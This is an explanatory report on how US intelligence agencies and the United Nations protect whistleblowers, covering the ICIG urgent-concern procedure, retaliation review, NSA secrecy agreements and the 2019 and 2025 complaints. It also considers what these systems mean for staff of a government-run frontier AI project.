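# Whistleblower protection in US intelligence agencies and the United Nations, and what it means for a frontier AI project

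## What does a whistleblower need, and who are the two kinds of insider?

Whistleblowing is when an insider reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. By 2015, at least 60 states had some protection for whistleblowers in national law, according to *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2015), a study for the UN General Assembly by the UN's independent expert on free expression at the time. Such laws don't work well for two kinds of employer. An intelligence agency works in secret, and an employee who takes classified papers to a newspaper may be committing a crime. An international organisation such as the United Nations has immunity from national courts, so an employee who is mistreated for speaking up usually cannot sue in the country where the office is. The United States and the UN have each built a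 separate system for these employees. If one government, or several together, took over building the most capable AI systems, the staff would need somewhere to report misconduct, and these two systems are the closest models.

Evidence about what happens to whistleblowers is thin and relies heavily on famous cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, the earliest from 1978 and the latest from 2020. At least 90% of these people worked for the organisation they reported. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Half made their first report to someone inside, but at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. The sample includes only people whose reports got through and became known, so it cannot show how often an informal conversation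 with an inspector resolves a concern, or how many complaints were never read. Research without this selection bias also finds that people move from inside to outside channels, which makes sense because people who get no answer inside have reason to try elsewhere.

### Which reports the rules protect

A protected disclosure is a report that follows the rules on what is reported, to whom and how, so nobody may lawfully punish its author for making it. US intelligence staff learn this as "the right information to the right people", a slogan from *What Is Whistleblowing?*, a guidance page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The right information is anything the employee reasonably believes to be evidence that someone has broken a law or an official rule, managed something very badly, wasted public money on a large scale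 or misused their powers. Evidence of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety also counts. The right people include supervisors up to the head of the agency, the Director of National Intelligence, and an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US agency, who reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Employees can also report to Congress through a set procedure.

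The UN has comparable conditions. According to the UN Ethics Office's *Protection Against Retaliation*, a staff member must report in good faith, within six years of learning of the misconduct, and with information or evidence that supports a reasonable belief that it happened. The report goes to the UN's internal investigators or to a designated official in their own part of the organisation. A report to anyone outside is protected only under "very specific and limited conditions".

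Reasonable belief is a forgiving standard. Kaye wanted people who report on reasonable grounds to keep their protection even if they turn out to be wrong, and regardless of their motive. The UN's "good faith" condition is riskier for whistleblowers, because a hostile manager can turn it into an inquiry into why the person spoke. FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations, also warns UN staff that reporting unsubstantiated rumours or false information is itself likely to be misconduct.

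Retaliation, which US lawyers often call "reprisal", is harm to a person's job, pay, standing or security clearance because of a report. The definition in ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?* covers dismissal, demotion and pay, and less obvious measures such as an order to undergo psychiatric testing. It also covers threats to a person's eligibility to see classified information. The difficult question is whether the report caused the harm. A US agency can defend itself by showing that it would more likely than not have taken the same step without the report, according to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history written for Congress by an analyst at its research service. Under the UN definition, the harmful act must aim to punish, intimidate or injure the person who reported.

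### Disputes, grievances and leaks

Many workplace complaints fall outside these definitions. An analyst who thinks the agency spends too much on satellites has a policy dispute, and neither system treats the analyst as a whistleblower for raising it. It would be wrongdoing, however, if the agency lied to Congress about what the satellites cost. A complaint about a missed promotion is a personal grievance, for which both employers have other channels. The UN Ethics Office adds that punishing someone for disagreeing with a management decision may still break other UN policies.

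A leak may give accurate information to the wrong recipient. ODNI warns that giving classified material to someone without a clearance and a need to know can bring administrative, civil or criminal penalties, and under its definition nobody who gives secrets to a reporter is a whistleblower. Kaye instead defines a whistleblower as anyone who exposes information that they reasonably believe to be true and to show a threat or harm to a specified public interest. That definition covers some leakers, because it can include a person who goes to the press after the official routes have failed.

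Sometimes the whole dispute is over which label fits the insider. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had fired said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

AI also makes it harder to tell a danger from a disagreement. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have found a real threat to public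 safety, or may disagree with the boss about an uncertain risk. The US intelligence rules handle this better than a statute limited to lawbreaking because they also cover dangers. But the danger has to be "substantial and specific", and it is far from clear what would meet that standard for a system whose worst behaviour has not happened yet.

### Two insiders

The US insider is an employee or contractor of one of the 18 government bodies that make up the intelligence community. Insiders usually cannot do their jobs without a security clearance, the official permission to see classified information, so withdrawing it can have much the same effect as firing them. Congress left intelligence employees out of the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, the general statute for federal staff, and made separate arrangements for them. DeVine traces these from a 1998 act that set up a way to complain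 but offered no specific protection against reprisal; the first specific protections came in 2012. ODNI, in *What Should I Report?*, tells staff that anyone who reasonably believes wrongdoing is occurring has a duty to report it. Secrecy and espionage laws also apply to these insiders. Kaye objects that such laws, in whatever country, can stop whistleblowers from arguing that the public needed to know.

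The UN insider is an international civil servant, who works for an international organisation, owes it loyalty, and may not take instructions from any government, including their own. Staff rules govern the job, and the UN's policy against retaliation also covers interns, volunteers, consultants and individual contractors. The UN can discipline these people, up to dismissal, but it cannot prosecute them, and most have no security clearance to lose.

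The UN has its own tribunals for staff disputes, but Kaye found that employees of international organisations generally cannot take a complaint of retaliation to national judges, and that human rights bodies are unlikely to step in. Kaye also thought these organisations were unusually sheltered from the press and the public, and anxious about their reputation because they depend on governments for money and political support. This gives them a motive to keep bad news from getting out.

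### Five tests

Kaye set out principles for ordinary public bodies, security agencies and international organisations. Those that determine whether a reporting system works in practice can be summarised as five tests.

1. Can the report reach someone independent of the accused? Internal channels often sit too close to the people they are meant to check.
2. Can that person act? An official who may only recommend depends on managers to carry the recommendation out, and the managers may be the problem.
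3. Does protection arrive in time? It has to come before the reporter has lost the job, the clearance or the career.
4. Can an outside judge enforce the protection? A promise that only the employer can enforce is worth as much as the employer's goodwill.
5. Is there a lawful way out if the inside route fails? The way out might lead to a legislature or another outside body, and in the last resort to the public.

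Suppose a nurse finds that a hospital pharmacist is watering down drugs. The hospital passes the first test because it pays an outside firm to answer its complaints line, so the nurse's call reaches somebody with no stake in the matter. It fails the second because the firm can only forward the complaint to the hospital's managers, who ignore it. Now suppose the managers sack the nurse, and four years later a court orders them to give the job back. This satisfies the fourth test, because an outside judge has enforced the protection, but fails the third, because the nurse has spent four years out of work.

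The second test deserves more attention, because debate about whistleblowers tends to focus on punishment. In Beri and Baker's cases, at least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% feared retaliation. These people reported anyway, and the doubt may well have been stronger among those who stayed silent, though the data cannot show this.

The fifth is the most contested. Kaye described a sequence: a person who reasonably sees no remedy inside may go to an external but confidential body, such as an ombudsman or a legislative committee, and if that too is useless, to the media or civil society. A government that wants to punish the person should then have to prove that the distrust was unreasonable. The European Court of Human Rights, by Kaye's account, weighs six things when someone has gone public:

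- whether another authority or effective remedy was available
- how strong the public's interest in the information was
- whether the information was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure did to the institution
- the person's motive
- how heavy the penalty was

The official US case for closed channels starts from the damage that disclosing secrets can do, which ODNI describes as potentially grave. The agencies still need those channels to work well. DeVine explains that employees who trust the official route are more likely to use it and so keep classified information safe, while those who don't may say nothing or go outside. A system that does badly on the first four tests therefore makes the fifth more pressing and leaks more likely, whatever the law provides.

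### National and joint AI projects

A frontier AI project is an organisation that develops the most capable AI systems. Private companies do most of this work today. In a national project, a single government would run it, and people usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as part of a race they consider profoundly dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expects a national project to absorb friendly AI projects and block adversaries.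 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) rates a fully state-run programme very unlikely because of its cost, the legal challenges and a lack of state capacity.

In a joint project, several states would share control. The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation Forethought. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few countries essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies would build the systems under contract, in data centres spread across the member countries and under very strong information security. The project would be very different from a UN agency,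 and Forethought treats a UN-led global project as a separate and less feasible option. Many of the people best placed to notice something wrong would work for a contractor, and might be neither intelligence officers nor international civil servants.

In either kind of project, few outsiders could see the systems, the tests or the orders. The security that stops a rival from stealing a model also keeps out journalists, academics and most legislators. An engineer inside might be one of a handful of people who know that a system failed a safety test, or that someone senior ordered the team to ignore the result. The stakes rise if there is only one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes, with considerable uncertainty, that centralising the work would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Beri and Baker suggest that an international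 whistleblower programme would also make it riskier for a country to cheat on an AI agreement.

Existing whistleblower protections are generally stronger in the public sector than in the private sector, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so those insiders might be better protected if AI work moved from companies into government. But a government that regarded the project as a national secret might well place it in or near the intelligence community, and the general federal whistleblower statute does not cover intelligence community employees.

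## How can a US intelligence employee lawfully report wrongdoing?

Intelligence employees who suffer retaliation cannot take their case to the Office of Special Counsel, the independent US agency that investigates such claims for most federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 applies only to federal staff outside the intelligence community who, as DeVine describes them, work in an unclassified environment. Under the U.S. Code, the President can extend this exclusion to any agency, or any unit of one, by determining that its principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. A government could therefore exclude a new secret project from the Act if it could plausibly describe the work as intelligence.

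Intelligence employees are treated separately because their evidence is often classified. That justifies a separate channel in which staff with security clearances receive the reports. It is a weaker reason for letting the agency make the final decision on whether it retaliated, as the present system does.

### How Congress and the White House built the system

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 only gave employees and contractors a way to take a serious complaint to the House and Senate intelligence committees through an inspector general. Congress had its own needs in mind, having found that the lack of such a route "may have impaired the flow of information" to the committees. It also acknowledged that fear of reprisal might keep people quiet, but despite the act's name, it included nothing to stop managers from punishing people who complained.

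In 2010 Congress created the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), who is responsible for the community as a whole. Until then each agency had its own inspector general, and none could examine a problem that crossed agency lines, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, the President appoints the ICIG with the Senate's consent. Only the President can remove the ICIG, and must give the intelligence committees detailed written reasons 30 days beforehand. But the ICIG works under the "general supervision" of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), whose programmes the ICIG investigates.

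The 2010 law included a general ban on reprisals against employees who complain to the ICIG, unless they knew the complaint was false or wilfully disregarded whether it was true. It set out no process for deciding whether a reprisal had happened and no remedy for the victim.

The law also entitles the ICIG to see any relevant record, however highly classified, but its access is more limited in practice. The ICIG can subpoena private parties but not US agencies, and its office reported "substantive delays" in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. The ICIG's office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the DNI's office, and often has to request them through units close to, or even led by, the people under investigation. It warned that this creates opportunities for concealment.

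President Obama introduced specific protection against retaliation in October 2012, when he signed Presidential Policy Directive 19. The directive listed the personnel actions that managers may not take in response to a protected disclosure, and it forbade retaliation through an employee's security clearance. Each agency had to set up a process for reviewing retaliation complaints. An employee who had exhausted that process could request an external review by a panel of three inspectors general.

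Congress enacted these protections in July 2014, in Title VI of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014. It also added the intelligence committees and their members to those who may receive a protected disclosure. Employees who appeal the loss of a security clearance should, as far as practicable, keep their government employment status until the appeal ends.

Contractors had to wait longer than employees for job protection. They had been able to send complaints to Congress since 1998, and a 2014 directive from the DNI protected their clearances, but neither the 2012 directive nor the 2014 act protected their jobs. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified documents in 2013 while working for a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic surveillance agency, said that official channels offered contractors no protection. In January 2018 Congress gave intelligence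 contractors protections similar to those of employees against retaliation through personnel actions or the loss of a clearance.

Whether contractors are covered still depends on who employs them. One person told the ICIG that a defence contractor was using top secret information to make products that it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence". The ICIG's office replied that the complainant could not use the route to Congress because their employer did not qualify under the intelligence statute. The office referred the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

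### The changes since 2019

Congress gave the external review panels a statutory basis in December 2019, according to the U.S. Code, though DeVine dates the step to an act of 2022. That act, passed in March 2022, made several other repairs:

- A threat of reprisal now counts as a prohibited act, even if the manager never carries it out.
- Employees and contractors can report "mismanagement", where parts of the earlier law had required "gross mismanagement".
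- Supervisors joined the statutory list of people who can receive a protected disclosure.
- Inspectors general have "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern, a question that had been in dispute since a 2019 complaint about President Trump.

A second act, in December 2022, broadened the definition of "urgent concern." The matter no longer has to involve classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG can now be about any of the federal government's intelligence activities, not just those under the DNI's authority.

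DeVine's history stops in March 2024, and the law now appears to cover former employees and contractors' employees. The version of the ICIG statute that runs to December 2022 mentions only current ones, but the ICIG's 2026 report treats former ones as eligible too. The parallel statute for other inspectors general also covers former employees and contractors if the report relates to their time in the job, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §416*, a summary of the current text. That statute also allows employees to disclose classified information to an inspector general if they follow the security rules.

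The intelligence part of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has no section devoted to whistleblowers. Its closest provision requires training on analytic standards to explain how to report bias or politicisation in intelligence analysis. A bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further and address a weakness in the process for reporting to Congress.

### What counts as an urgent concern

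The ICIG opened 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026, and only seven people submitted an "urgent concern". The rest made ordinary complaints, which the ICIG may investigate but does not have to pass to Congress within any set time.

An urgent concern is any one of the following:

- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It has to be a matter of national security and cannot be a difference of opinion about public policy.
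- A false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, or the wilful withholding of such a fact from Congress.
- A reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

Urgent concerns are a narrower category than protected disclosures. A report about a danger to public safety can be a protected disclosure whatever caused the danger, but it can be an urgent concern only if an intelligence activity caused it. The employee must also intend to tell Congress. When one complainant no longer intended to do so, the Intelligence Community Inspector General's office ended the urgent-concern process and kept the allegations under ordinary review.

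Workplace disputes usually fall outside the definition too. In another of the seven cases, an employee alleged that an agency's equal opportunity office had mishandled a discrimination complaint and leaked protected information, which affected the complainant's performance review. The ICIG treated this as an individual employment grievance and pointed the employee to other remedies.

### From complaint to Congress in 21 days

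Suppose an NSA engineer discovers that the agency has told the intelligence committees it shut down a surveillance programme that is still running. That would be a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity. The engineer takes the complaint to the ICIG on 1 March.

1. The ICIG has 14 calendar days, counting the day of receipt, to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". The deadline is 14 March. The ICIG does not have to establish by then that the allegation is true.
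2. If it appears credible, the ICIG sends it to the DNI with a notice of that decision.
3. The DNI has seven calendar days to forward everything to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The DNI may add comments. If the complaint reached the DNI on 14 March, the committees should have it by 21 March.
4. The ICIG must tell the engineer about each of these actions within three days of taking it.

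The engineer can also tell a member or staffer of either committee that a complaint exists and when it was filed. This permission doesn't cover the complaint's contents. It is still a useful safeguard, because a committee that knows the filing date can ask why nothing has arrived.

The engineer could have gone to the NSA's own inspector general instead, under a parallel statute. Inspectors general at the NSA and the other Pentagon intelligence agencies receive such complaints on behalf of the Pentagon's inspector general and must pass them on within seven days. The CIA has its own version. Under these procedures, the agency head forwards the complaint to Congress. If the complaint creates a conflict of interest for the agency head, it goes back to the inspector general, who sends it to the DNI or, for the Pentagon's agencies, the Secretary of Defense.

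Under the ICIG statute, at least as amended to December 2022, even a complaint about the DNI goes to the DNI for forwarding. The ICIG must separately notify the committees immediately if an investigation focuses on a current or former senior intelligence official, which would include the DNI. But that duty applies only if the ICIG has opened an investigation, and an employee cannot force the ICIG to open one.

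Courts cannot review actions that the DNI or the ICIG takes under this procedure, so an employee cannot sue over a missed deadline. If the DNI delays or withholds a complaint, it is up to Congress to object, which it can do only if it knows that the complaint exists.

The ICIG does not always know which complaints other inspectors general have received. A 2019 law required a system for notifying the ICIG of whistleblower complaints made elsewhere in the intelligence community about programmes under the DNI. In 2026 the office was still compiling reports by hand from "the few participating" inspectors general, and it said this did not meet the legal requirement.

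### When the inspector general says no

An employee can still take a complaint to the intelligence committees if the ICIG does not find it credible, passes on an inaccurate version, or does not pass it on at all. Congress requires the employee to first give the DNI, through the ICIG, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact the committees. The employee must then obtain and follow the DNI's directions on how to contact them securely.

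The security rationale is reasonable, since someone who has never briefed a committee may not know which rooms, phones and staff members are cleared for the material. But the employee must disclose the accusation to the head of the intelligence community before telling Congress. In *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, the watchdog group POGO calls this requirement an unnecessary hurdle and wants employees to be able to go directly to any congressional committee with jurisdiction over the matter, including those that do not specialise in intelligence.

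The statute also gives the DNI no deadline for issuing the directions. The employee may not go ahead without them, so a slow reply has the same effect as a refusal. The bill for fiscal year 2027 would close this gap by requiring inspectors general to provide security guidance within seven calendar days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill had not become law as of August 2026. By then, the handling of a 2025 complaint had become a public dispute. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, the DNI at the time, told reporters that every action she took was lawful, The Independent reported.

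An employee may have no path to the committees if their complaint is judged "not urgent" rather than "not credible". In the flowchart published by the ICIG's office, the first step is to decide whether the complaint meets the legal definition of an urgent concern. If it doesn't, the process is "complete". The flowchart shows a path to the committees only for complaints that meet the definition but do not appear credible. DeVine reads the law more broadly, and thinks Congress wanted employees to be able to reach the committees whether or not anyone judged their complaint urgent, as long as they protected classified information.

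The choice between these readings affects real complaints. The ICIG received seven submissions in the six months to March 2026 and found no urgent concerns. It judged that three did not meet the definition. Of the other four, two came from ineligible complainants, one was withdrawn and one was still open. One of the three rejected complaints alleged that an intelligence employee had told a subordinate to collect information on Americans unlawfully. The ICIG ruled that this was not an urgent concern because no collection had taken place, witnesses contradicted the complainant and no records supported the allegation. Most of those are reasons to doubt the allegation, not reasons to conclude that unlawful spying on Americans falls outside the definition.

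The office's table lists all three rejected complaints as neither urgent nor apparently credible, so the office may not have meant to distinguish sharply between the two findings. But on its flowchart, a complaint can still go to the committees if it is found not credible, but not if it is found not urgent. The 2022 amendment gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent. This shields the decision from interference by the White House or the Justice Department, but it also means that nobody else in the executive branch can correct an inspector general who applies the definition of urgency too strictly.

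An employee who goes to the intelligence committees without following the procedure takes a considerable risk. The 2014 act lists the committees and their members as lawful recipients of a protected disclosure, but according to DeVine, the protections do not cover disclosures that ignore the prescribed rules for protecting classified information. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the employee to give notice and wait for the directions.

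### The DNI can stop an investigation

The DNI may prohibit the ICIG from starting, continuing or finishing any investigation, audit or review if the DNI determines that this is necessary to protect "vital national security interests". Nobody has to approve the decision in advance. Within seven days, the DNI must send the intelligence committees a statement of the reasons, and the ICIG may send the committees comments on that statement.

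The DNI has the power to stop an investigation because an investigator who interviews the wrong people could expose an agent or disrupt an operation under way. Having to explain the decision to Congress should discourage the DNI from using this power to hide an embarrassment. But the committees can object only after the investigation has stopped, and the DNI, who decides what counts as a vital interest, may have the most to lose from the investigation.

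The ICIG has other ways to alert the committees without going through the DNI. The ICIG must report to the committees immediately after failing to resolve a disagreement with the DNI that affects the ICIG's duties, or after trying every way to get significant documents and failing. An ICIG willing to use these powers can make it hard for a DNI to keep a case from the committees, but the powers are of little help to a whistleblower if the ICIG agrees with the DNI or prefers to avoid a confrontation.

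### What happens to a claim of retaliation

Retaliation is harder if the boss does not know who complained. The ICIG may not reveal an employee's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation or is made to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute. The rule binds only the inspector general who handles the complaint. DeVine notes that it does not protect the employee if someone else, such as a journalist or a member of Congress, learns the name and publishes it.

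Employees who suffer retaliation first go to their own agency's inspector general. If that fails, they can ask the ICIG for an external review panel, as can contractors. The stages below come from the Code and ODNI guidance.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency review | The agency's inspector general | Depends on the agency's process | Investigate and recommend a remedy to the agency head |
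| Request for a panel | The employee or contractor | 60 days after the agency's final written decision | Ask the ICIG to convene a panel |
| Decision on the request | The ICIG | None in the panel statute | Convene a panel or refuse |
| Panel review | The ICIG and two other inspectors general | 270 days after the panel convenes | Recommend a remedy |
| Response | The agency head | 90 days | Accept or reject the recommendation |

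The panel is reasonably independent of the accused agency. Its members come from a list of 11 other inspectors general as well as the ICIG, and the inspector general of the agency that made the disputed decision cannot sit on it. The panel can recommend that the agency put the employee back, as nearly as possible, in the job they would have had without the reprisal. If the employee lost a clearance, it can recommend only that the agency reconsider their eligibility "consistent with national security".

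Getting a panel is difficult, and nobody has a right to one. The ICIG's office says a panel considers whether the agency's original decision was a "clear error", which is harder to show than an ordinary mistake. In the six months to March 2026, the office received five new requests, closed three and had 28 under evaluation. At that pace it would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if no new requests arrived. The pace may improve, because the office moved the programme to its legal staff in February 2026 to speed it up. Even when the ICIG convenes a panel immediately, the panel and the agency head can take a combined 360 days, in addition to the time taken by the agency's own review, and the employee may have no income while they wait.

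At the final stage, the agency head can refuse the panel's recommendation. The statute calls for the agency head to give it "full consideration" and to report to the panel and the DNI on what the agency has done. If the agency head does not report back, the DNI must tell the President. The first stage has the same weakness because the agency head can decline to correct a reprisal even after the agency's inspector general finds that it took place. POGO objects that enforcement lies with the people who allowed the retaliation to occur, and wants independent adjudicators with the power to grant relief.

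Agency heads have some reason to keep the final decision on clearances. They are responsible for who sees their agency's secrets, and an outside panel that could order them to restore a clearance would take away part of that responsibility. Refusing a panel's recommendation also has political consequences, because the ICIG reports every recommendation and the agency's response to the intelligence committees each year. But this argument applies mainly to clearances, and does not justify letting an agency reject a finding that it denied someone a promotion as punishment.

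### The agency's defence and the courts

The agency can also defend itself on the merits by showing that it would have taken the same action without the report. It has to prove this only by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning a probability above 50%. Suppose an analyst reports illegal surveillance and loses their clearance a month later, and the agency produces an older file about undeclared foreign travel. The agency wins if the reviewers think it 55% likely that it would have revoked the clearance for the travel alone. The ordinary federal whistleblower statute requires agencies to provide clear and convincing evidence, a considerably heavier burden.

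The lower standard matters more in intelligence work because the agency usually holds the evidence, such as records of how it treated other people with similar files, and the analyst may not be cleared to see it.

A court is unlikely to reconsider whether a clearance action was retaliatory, because the 2014 act does not permit judicial review of those decisions and gives employees no right to sue. An employee usually has 90 days to appeal within the agency against the loss of a clearance. Since 2022, an employee who misses that deadline can ask for more time, but must provide "substantial credible evidence" of why they were late and why enforcing the limit would be unfair.

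### The secrecy agreements at the NSA

The non-disclosure agreement that employees sign is the document most likely to mislead them about these rights. Congress has tried to deal with this through its spending laws, which bar the government from spending money to implement or enforce such an agreement unless it contains a set paragraph. The paragraph explains that the agreement does not override the employee's existing rights, including the rights to communicate with Congress and to report wrongdoing to an inspector general.

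The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (August 2026) examined five agreements that the NSA had written itself and found that none had the current required wording on whistleblower protections. The Security Agreement that new employees sign included some language about these protections. The other four did not mention them. Those four were for small groups, such as test proctors and members of an advisory board that was no longer active.

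The inspectors found that the wording was also missing from five other forms, which implied a duty of secrecy but were not labelled as non-disclosure agreements. The template for the electronic forms that people accept when they gain access to especially restricted programmes lacked it too. This may be the most serious omission, because people in those programmes see things that very few others can report. The total number of faulty agreements is unknown. No NSA office is in charge of them, and the agency could not produce a list.

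The omission probably affected employees less than these findings suggest. New recruits also sign two government-wide forms that contain the current wording, and all employees take whistleblower training every year. The omission doesn't remove anyone's legal rights. If anything, it weakens the agency's position, because the agency isn't allowed to spend money enforcing a form that lacks the paragraph. But a test proctor who rereads their agreement before deciding whether to speak up will find a duty of secrecy but no mention of whistleblower protections. The inspectors also warned that people who accept the electronic forms may not realise they can still report concerns.

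After an inquiry from Senator Charles Grassley, the inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had also warned the NSA about possible problems. The office opened a formal evaluation only after the coordinator found that the agency had not made the necessary changes. The NSA has agreed to all three of the office's recommendations: to revise the existing agreements, set up a process to keep them current, and make named officials responsible for that process. The Trump administration is considering a standard non-disclosure agreement for the whole government, and critics in both parties worry that it would discourage people from speaking up, according to Government Executive (2026).

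## Do urgent complaints reach Congress?

The ICIG's office received 52 urgent concern complaints over five fiscal years, according to *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), which Christopher Fox, the current ICIG, wrote for a closed House Intelligence Committee hearing. The public knows the details of only two such complaints, one from 2019 about President Trump and one from 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI. Neither is typical, because few complaints accuse someone so senior. But both are good tests of the procedure, because the accused or officials close to them were in a position to hold the complaint back.

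### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

On 25 July 2019 Trump spoke by phone to Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, and asked for a "favor". Trump wanted Zelensky to announce an investigation of Democrats including Joe Biden, a rival in the 2020 election, as Klepper (2026) recounts in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*. A CIA employee heard about the call from colleagues and filed a complaint on 12 August with Michael Atkinson, the ICIG at the time. Atkinson found that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, who had seven days, until 2 September, to forward it to the intelligence committees.

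Maguire did not forward it. His office had asked the Justice Department whether the law required him to, and on 3 September the department's lawyers answered that it did not. An urgent concern had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the DNI's authority. The lawyers argued that a president's conversation with a foreign leader did not meet this requirement, whether or not the allegations were true.

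Atkinson disagreed, but he could not send the complaint to Congress himself. On 9 September he wrote to the House Intelligence Committee that an urgent concern existed, without describing it. The letter led the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, to subpoena Maguire. Newspapers took up the story, and the committees received the complaint on 25 September, 23 days late. The White House published its record of the call the same day. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

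The procedure failed at the step where the DNI was supposed to forward a complaint that the ICIG had judged credible and urgent. The statute required the DNI to forward such complaints, but it did not specify who made the final decision on whether a complaint was urgent. The Justice Department could therefore exempt a complaint from the procedure by interpreting the definition of "urgent" narrowly.

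The 2022 amendments closed this gap by letting only inspectors general decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. The amendments also widened the definition of an urgent concern, though it might still not have covered the Ukraine call, because the call was diplomacy. But under the new rule, Maguire could not have relied on the Justice Department's view of whether the complaint qualified.

Trump fired Atkinson on 3 April 2020. He gave the intelligence committees the 30 days' notice the law required, but put Atkinson on leave immediately. A president must now also give 15 days' notice before putting an ICIG on leave, except in an urgent safety or security case, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*.

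### The 2026 attack on the 2019 complaint

Gabbard's office returned to the case on 13 April 2026 with a press release, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump* (2026), and a set of newly declassified interview notes and testimony. The release accuses Atkinson of bending the whistleblower process to political ends:

- Atkinson's team interviewed only four people: the whistleblower, a colleague of the whistleblower and two character references. None of them had first-hand knowledge of the call.
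- Atkinson knew that a transcript of the call existed and never asked for it.
- He ignored the Justice Department's opinion.
- The whistleblower, a registered Democrat who had worked with Biden, did not tell investigators about an earlier conversation with Democratic staff of the House committee.

Critics who fault the evidence misunderstand what Atkinson had to do. He had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and the statute does not require first-hand knowledge. ODNI quotes his testimony that he had not investigated whether the alleged actions took place, as if this were an admission. But the law leaves the fuller inquiry for later, and Congress carried one out. Asking for the transcript would have been sensible, though the White House might well not have produced it within two weeks. The record it later published confirmed that Trump had asked for the favour.

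ODNI overstates its charge about the Justice Department. It writes at one point in the release that Atkinson sent the complaint to Congress in defiance of the department, and at another, accurately, that he wrote to tell the committee that the complaint existed. Congress has since given the ICIG the authority that ODNI faults Atkinson for asserting.

The whistleblower's silence about contacting House staff is more serious. Investigators had asked who else knew of the disclosure, and the whistleblower corrected the answer only in October 2019, after the press had reported the contact. An investigator judging credibility would want to know this. The omission gave Trump's supporters a reason to treat the complaint as a partisan operation, though it does not change what Trump said to Zelensky. Maguire, who had held the complaint back, told the House committee in September 2019 that he thought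 the whistleblower had done the right thing.

Two days after the release, ODNI confirmed that it had sent the Justice Department a criminal referral about "one or more former employees" of the intelligence community, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). Fox News reported that the referrals covered both the whistleblower and Atkinson. A referral is only a request that prosecutors look at a case. *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment*, by Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas, reports that Gabbard deferred to the Justice Department when asked which laws the two might have broken.

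Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, replied that the referral would come to nothing "because no misconduct occurred" but would frighten future whistleblowers. He suspected that this fear was the purpose. Himes is a partisan too, but his prediction about whistleblowers is plausible, because an employee considering an urgent complaint can now see that a later administration may ask prosecutors to investigate both the person who complained and the official who passed the complaint on, even almost seven years later.

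### The 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

The later complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes", and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, also for political reasons, to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The Associated Press (2026) identified the accused person as Gabbard and the lawyers as her general counsel's office. Gabbard denied the allegations.

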